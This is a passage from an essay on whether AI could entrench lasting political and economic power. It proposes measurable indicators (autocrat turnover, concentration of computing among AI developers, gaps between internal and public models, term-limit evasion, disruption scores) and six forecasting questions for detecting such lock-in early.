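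If there are objective moral truths, people might discover them and still not act on them. Billionaires could give away far more than they do without getting poorer, yet Forethought estimates that their philanthropy amounts to about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year. If there are no such truths, people who start with different intuitions have no obvious reason to reach the same conclusions. Lukas Gloor, commenting on Larks's essay, adds that the result could depend on who else takes part and on the order in which people hear the arguments. MacAskill is very uncertain, and can imagine anything from large parts of humanity converging to nobody agreeing.

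If people's values don't converge, any single lasting order will be a failure by the standards of many thoughtful people, however long its founders reflected. Forethought proposes letting groups with different values trade instead. For example, a group that cares mostly about Earth and its surroundings could keep the Milky Way, while one that wants as many happy lives as possible settles other galaxies. Both would get almost everything they wanted. Trade works less well between two groups that each want all the galaxies for different kinds of happiness. It also requires that many groups hold some power, and that a majority can't ban whatever a minority values most.

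MacAskill says his biggest worry about sharing power is extortion. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care pay him. A permanent rule against it might be worth having, but Forethought isn't sure that every group would accept one or that it would last.

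## What forecasters could measure

People who disagree about which lasting orders would be bad could still agree on how to notice one forming. Existing forecasts help little with this, because nobody alive will find out whether 80,000 Hours or Caplan made the better guess about stable totalitarianism.

Waiting a century wouldn't settle much. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance that a permanent world regime will exist in 2126, and another gives 5%. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. If no such regime exists in 2126, the two forecasters score 0.000009 and 0.0025, both nearly perfect. The first gave that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second gave it 95%, so it is little evidence for one forecast over the other.

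Forecasters get better when their questions resolve often, so they need events that could happen within one to ten years and would be more likely if stagnation were setting in. Those events should also be unlikely otherwise, which is harder to satisfy. For example, rulers might stay in office longer because AI protects them, but also because they are healthier than their predecessors or better liked.

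### Ten indicators

Some of the data already exist. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each big AI developer uses (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, counts presidents who get round term limits (Grothe and Vaughan, *Overstaying Their Welcome*, 2026). Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* covers the turnover of dictators from 1946 to 2010. Several other indicators have no agreed measure, and someone would have to start collecting the data.

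| Indicator | Source | Latest value | Warning | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | | | | |
| Turnover of autocrats | Databases of leaders, such as the one Geddes and colleagues used | 92 autocracies; past averages of 7 to 12 years in power | 12 or fewer departures in three years | An out-of-date base rate |
| Computing used by the largest developers | Epoch AI | Top five used about 38% at the end of 2025 | One developer passes 25% | One company's products become popular |
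| Gap between internal and public models | Company reports | No agreed measure; open models trail closed ones by four months | The gap grows while AI research speeds up | A company holds back a model for safety tests |
| Policing and weapons that work without human consent | Purchase contracts | No agreed measure | Police or soldiers can no longer stop an operation by refusing | Automatic defences against missiles |
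| INSTITUTIONS | | | | |
| Amendments that help incumbents | Grothe and Vaughan | Leaders in at least 36 countries have evaded term limits | It happens in a country rated Free | The attempt provokes the leader's removal |
| Expiry and review clauses in AI-run administration | Audits of government systems | No agreed measure | Reviews renew every system | The systems work well |
| New parties and firms | Election results, business registers | Roughly 8% of US firms were new each year in the 2010s | Entry falls most where AI use is heaviest | An ageing population |
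| IDEAS | | | | |
| Topic diversity | Chat logs, as Qiu and colleagues used | Fell among GPT-4 users over about a year | Repeated falls after model updates | People move some tasks to other tools |
| Disruption scores | Citation databases | Papers' average fell over 90% from 1945 to 2010 | A faster fall in fields that use AI most | Longer reference lists |
| Similarity across AI models | Repeats of Jiang and colleagues' test | 0.71 to 0.82 in 2025 | The average passes 0.82 | Requests with few good answers |

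Six of these could give early warning: computing, the gap between models, automated force, review clauses, topic diversity and similarity across models. They can change within a year or two, while people still have other ways to respond. But they mostly show that someone could entrench an arrangement, or that conditions favour entrenchment. For example, a government may automate its police and never use them against its opponents.

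Turnover, new parties and disruption scores are late signs because they record what has already happened. Amendments to term limits fall between early and late signs, since a president usually abolishes his term limit a few years before he would have had to leave. Late signs are more convincing but could come too late to be useful. If MacAskill is right that a regime can use ten secure years to secure the next twenty, a test that needs ten years of data could produce its result just as the regime became much harder to remove.

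### Who controls the computing

An AI developer with far more computing power than its rivals could run more AI workers and improve its models faster. Epoch AI measures each developer's computing power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The order at the top is uncertain, since DeepMind's figure could be from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

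Together the five used about 6.1 million chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were working worldwide if chips take three months to go from sale to use, which gives the five a 38% share. If chips take six months, only about 12 million were working and the share is 51%. A forecaster who used one assumption this year and the other next year could find a large change in the share even if it had stayed the same.

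A combined share also doesn't show whether one developer is pulling away from the other four. The effective number of developers does:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²)

where each s is a developer's share of the group's computing. Five equal developers give 5. The estimates for 2025 give 4.5, so computing was spread quite evenly among the leaders. If one had 80% and the others 5% each, the number would be about 1.5, even if the group's share of the world total hadn't moved.

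Computing could become concentrated quickly. OpenAI's computing has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and keep up that relative pace. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This could happen even if both companies were only trying to win customers, not power. Epoch doubts that the pace can last once the leaders run out of other companies' chips to rent, unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

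Owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Anthropic has agreed to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI, a rival. Owners can refuse to renew a lease, which gives them some hold over developers. If a developer came to own all of its chips, it would no longer face that check, even though its measured use would stay the same.

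Nvidia uses the phrase "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support. These projects made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies, rather than governments, seem to own most of them. China's largest sites are still small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts one big data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of what OpenAI was using a year ago.

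Comparisons between countries are less reliable than comparisons between American companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, and the ownership figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leave out chips smuggled into China. An apparent fall in American dominance could therefore mean only that Epoch had started counting more of other countries' chips.

### Models the public can't use

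Most people judge AI by the models they can try, but an AI company's own staff usually have a better one. Chan and colleagues point out that much of the automation of AI research could happen where outsiders can't see it. Outsiders could therefore miss rapid changes. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's October batch of mathematics papers came from a model it had not released.

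Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI companies' internal use of their own models or don't specify what companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but unevenly. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard disclosures, including the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the procedure for deciding whether to use a system more widely inside the company. To judge who is gaining power, outsiders would also need to know when staff began using each model and when the public first got access to one as capable.

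The closest regular measure compares models that anyone can download with the best ones that companies keep on their own servers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), downloadable models have trailed by four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. The measure excludes unreleased models, but it shows how soon people outside the leading companies can run something comparable without permission.

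A gap in months can also stay the same while its importance grows. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI took over all AI research and nothing else held progress back, it could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A four-month lead would then equal forty months of progress at today's pace.

Automated force is harder to track because governments keep much of it secret. The number of people who would have to refuse an order before an operation failed is a better measure than the number of drones or cameras, since many of those still need a person to approve each strike or make each arrest. Analysts could estimate it from purchase contracts, staffing levels and published rules on who must approve what. A count of automated weapons could also include some that can't be used to disperse a crowd, such as the guns ships have long carried that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

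### Counting departures

Turnover among autocrats is the easiest indicator to test, because there are many autocrats and it is usually obvious when one leaves. Start with round numbers. If there are 90 autocracies and 8% of their leaders leave each year, about 22 should leave in three years. If departures are independent, the chance of exactly k of them is

e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

where m is the expected number. Adding up the chances for 0 to 11 gives about 1%, so 11 or fewer departures would be a reasonable alarm.

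Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies. The rate at which autocrats leave power is less certain. Geddes and colleagues report that autocrats lasted about seven years on average before someone ousted them, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions. Sandberg's model of dictators gave an average of about twelve years. The table shows what each average implies, and how often the test would detect the change if AI had cut departures by a quarter or by half.

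| Assumed rate and period | Expected departures | Alarm at or below | Notices a cut of a quarter | Notices a cut of half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 a year, three years | 39 | 25 | 23% | 90% |
| 1 in 12 a year, three years | 23 | 12 | 12% | 63% |
| 1 in 12 a year, ten years | 77 | 56 | 46% | Over 99% |

Choosing the wrong rate would ruin the test. If forecasters assume a rate of 1 in 7 but the true rate is now 1 in 12, the count will be 25 or lower about 70% of the time even if AI has no effect.

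The lower rate, a 1 in 12 chance of leaving office each year, looks safer. If every autocrat had a 1 in 7 chance, about 4 of the 92 would be expected to have been in office for 20 years or more. At 1 in 12, the expected number is about 16. Grothe and Vaughan list 12, and their list leaves out monarchs. The higher rate could still be right for new leaders, who are much easier to remove than established ones, but then the expected number of departures depends on how many leaders are new.

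The rate at which leaders lose power also depends on the kind of regime. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, about 5% of monarchs lost power each year, compared with 16% to 20% of leaders in military dictatorships. If ten countries changed regime type and their rate fell from 18% to 5%, the expected number of departures over three years would drop by about four, even though no ruler had become better at holding power.

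The test can detect a large effect within a few years, but present-day AI probably has a small one, perhaps a 6% reduction in the risk to long-serving rulers. A reduction of that size across all autocracies would trigger the three-year alarm about 2% of the time, hardly more often than it would go off by chance.

#### Which departures matter

A leader can leave without much else changing. Fewer than half of the leadership changes that Geddes and colleagues studied ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Deaths in office are especially uninformative, since Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that they rarely lead to a new system.

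Counting how many regimes end would address the question more directly, but that baseline has changed too. Democracy Digest cites research that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. For 92 regimes, the older figure implies about 28 endings in three years and the newer one about 11. A forecaster who used the older figure today would wrongly attribute to AI a decline that began when facial recognition barely worked.

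How autocrats lose power is more revealing, because AI should help them more against popular revolts than against coups. *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014) reports that revolts accounted for 4% of autocrats' departures during the Cold War and 12% afterwards. Coups fell from about half of departures in the 1960s and 1970s to less than a tenth. If AI surveillance helps prevent revolts, their share of departures should fall again, and fall most in the countries that bought the most surveillance technology. Three years would be too short to tell, because only about three autocrats would be expected to fall to revolts in that time, and there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none even if surveillance had no effect.

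In 2014 the same two researchers expected social media to make revolts more common. They and Joseph Wright later wrote about autocracies using digital tools to prevent revolts. Forecasters should be slow to assume they know which side a new technology will help.

### Rules that people can still change

Frequent constitutional amendments don't necessarily protect a country from stagnation, because some make those in power harder to remove. In 2024 Togo replaced its presidential system with a parliamentary one, and Faure Gnassingbé, president since his father's death in 2005, moved to a new post with sweeping powers and no term limit. A simple count of amendments would treat this change as a sign of a very flexible constitution. Forecasters should count amendments that make those in power easier to remove separately from those that make them harder to remove.

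Grothe and Vaughan count six countries where presidents cleared a path to longer rule in 2025. Over 85% of the presidents trying to extend their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern countries rated Partly Free. A case in a country rated Free would therefore be a more serious warning than a dozen more in dictatorships. Evading a term limit also doesn't guarantee a long stay. One of the six presidents, Umaro Sissoco Embaló of Guinea-Bissau, lost power to his own army in November 2025.

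A failed attempt to break a rule is good evidence that the rule still works. In Senegal, the Constitutional Council stopped President Macky Sall from delaying the 2024 election. In Indonesia, power brokers in President Joko Widodo's own coalition kept him from seeking a third term. The evidence is much weaker in countries where nobody has tried to break the rule.

The same idea applies to AI that runs parts of a government, such as a system that assesses taxes or decides who gets benefits. An auditor could check whether each system has an expiry date, who can suspend it, and how often it has been suspended. How often systems are suspended matters most, because a review that always approves is of little use. Suppose officials review 200 systems a year, and each has an independent 5% chance of deserving to fail. Honest reviewers would pass all 200 less than once in 28,000 years. If every system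 passed, either the systems were far better than expected or nobody was really checking.

Forecasters could measure whether outsiders can still break into politics and business by tracking the share of parliamentary seats held by parties less than ten years old and the share of large companies that are equally young. Emmanuel Macron's party, for example, won a majority in the French parliament in June 2017, fourteen months after he founded it. Business formation in the United States was falling for decades before chatbots existed, partly because the workforce was growing more slowly, so only a faster fall in the industries that use AI most would suggest that AI was a cause.

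### Whether new ideas replace old ones

Measures of variety show how many ideas are in circulation, but a field could have plenty of variety and never abandon anything. Disruption scores are meant to capture replacement. A paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it and stop citing the work it was built on. Its score is

(a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If those numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the score is 0.4. The maximum is 1, for a paper that makes everyone forget its predecessors, and the minimum is −1.

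In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruption score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and that the score for patents had a similar but smaller fall from 1980. Critics replied that much of the fall came from gaps in the database, because a paper with no recorded references automatically gets the maximum score of 1 if anyone cites it, and older papers are more likely to be missing their references. Either way, the fall came before modern AI, so a low score today is weak evidence of AI's effect.

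AI could also lower the score without making science less original. Suppose AI tools make it easy to compile long reference lists, and 30 of the 60 researchers who would have cited only the new paper now cite an older one as well. The score falls from 0.4 to −0.2, though the paper's ideas are as influential as before. Forecasters could correct for this by comparing only papers whose reference lists are similar in length. They would also have to wait until 2031 to score this year's papers, because researchers usually calculate the score from five years of citations.

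Researchers can get quicker answers from chat logs and comparisons of AI models. They can easily repeat both kinds of study with each new generation of models, if they use the same requests and the same measure of similarity. They could also repeat the studies that found AI research covering a narrower range of topics each year, to see whether the gap between AI papers and others is growing.

### Six questions

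Forecasting sites such as Metaculus resolve each question by rules that its writer sets in advance. Someone could apply the rules for these six questions using the kinds of data described above.

1. How many autocrats will leave office between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029? Count every change of effective leader, for any reason, in the 92 countries classed as autocracies at the end of 2025, and stop counting a country once V-Dem classes it as a democracy. At a rate of 1 in 12 a year, the expected number is 23, with about a nine in ten chance of a number from 15 to 31.

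2. Will revolts remove three or fewer autocrats between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036? Count departures due to mass protests, uprisings, strikes or riots in the same countries. If revolts cause 12% of about 77 departures, nine are due, and three or fewer would happen about 2% of the time.

3. Will a president evade a term limit in a country rated Free between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028? Use the last Freedom House rating before the attempt, since the evasion could itself lower the rating. No current leader in the 2026 count governs a country rated Free, so the base rate is low, perhaps below 5%.

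4. Will one developer use more than 25% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2027? Divide Epoch AI's first central estimate for that date by its estimate of all chips sold by the end of September 2027. OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025. It would reach about 19% by growing fourfold a year while the world total tripled, and would need to grow about 4.5-fold a year to pass 25%.

5. Will downloadable models trail the best closed ones by more than eight months at the end of 2028? Use Epoch AI's latest estimate on that date. The gap was four months in mid-2026 and had recently widened a little, so it would have to double.

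6. Will answers from different companies' models have an average similarity above 0.82 by the end of 2028? Someone must repeat Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, with the same similarity measure, on the newest models from at least ten companies. If nobody does, the question is void. A typical pair of models would have to become more alike than the most similar pairs were in 2025.

The fourth and fifth questions could each resolve "yes" for harmless reasons. They are still worth asking, because a forecaster who did well on all six would have shown some understanding of what drives concentration and turnover. That would be a better reason to trust their guess about the next century than anything available now.

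### What would count against the stagnation thesis

The claim that AI protects rulers would be doubtful if the autocracies with the most surveillance kept losing leaders to revolts as often as other autocracies. The feedback loop between people and AI would look weak if users' topics became more varied after several model updates in a row. There would be less reason to fear a single dominant project if computing power spread to more developers and downloadable models caught up with the leading models. If governments regularly switched off AI systems that had failed a review, it would be harder to argue that automated institutions can't be changed.

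These results would count for more if AI use had grown a lot in the meantime. A decade in which autocrats fell at the usual rate but hardly any police force used AI would not be a test. Most arguments for permanent lock-in also depend on AGI, so someone who holds them can accept all these results and still say the danger hasn't started. That is a fair reply, but it means the next ten years can test only the weaker claim that AI is already pushing toward lock-in.

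The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence than an alarm. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI has halved the turnover of autocrats. The three-year test would detect a halving 63% of the time and raise a false alarm 1% of the time. An alarm should then raise the forecaster's probability to about 88%, while no alarm should lower it only to about 4%. But the 1% accounts only for chance. If an outdated base rate or a change in the mix of regimes raises the false alarm rate to 20%, an alarm should raise the probability to only 26%.

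Watching more indicators makes false alarms more likely. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Forecasters should therefore decide beforehand which combination of changes would change their minds, for example a fall in revolts together with a rise in automated policing in the same countries.

### Contentment, gaming and gadgets

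A country that rarely protests and keeps re-electing the same party may be one where nobody can change anything, or one where most people like things as they are. Opinion polls can help separate the two, but only where people aren't afraid to answer honestly. Forecasters could learn more from what happens when people are unhappy. If a government drops an unpopular tax, or loses office after a recession, its long run of victories probably reflected contentment. If its approval collapses and neither its policies nor the government changes, the calm had another cause. Forecasters who relied on polls and elections would still miss the contented subjects that MacAskill imagines, whose rulers chose their dispositions for them. To detect that, someone would have to monitor who controls the methods of shaping people's values before anyone used them.

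A measure also stops working once rulers have a reason to improve their score on it. Vladimir Putin gave up the Russian presidency in 2008 to comply with a limit of two consecutive terms, became prime minister, and returned as president in 2012. A count of presidents would have shown two changes of leader in four years. If aid or trade depended on turnover, more rulers would do the same. Companies could game the other indicators just as easily, for instance by training chatbots to mention a few eccentric opinions that no user would take seriously, or by releasing a model that does well on public benchmarks and little else. Databases that record who really holds power are harder to game than those that record titles. Researchers could also keep some test requests secret and change them often.

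Rapid technical progress is easily mistaken for an open society. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and a country with growth like that doesn't feel stagnant, even if its rulers never change. Teodoro Obiang has been president of Equatorial Guinea since 1979, while personal computers, the web, mobile phones and chatbots have spread around the world.
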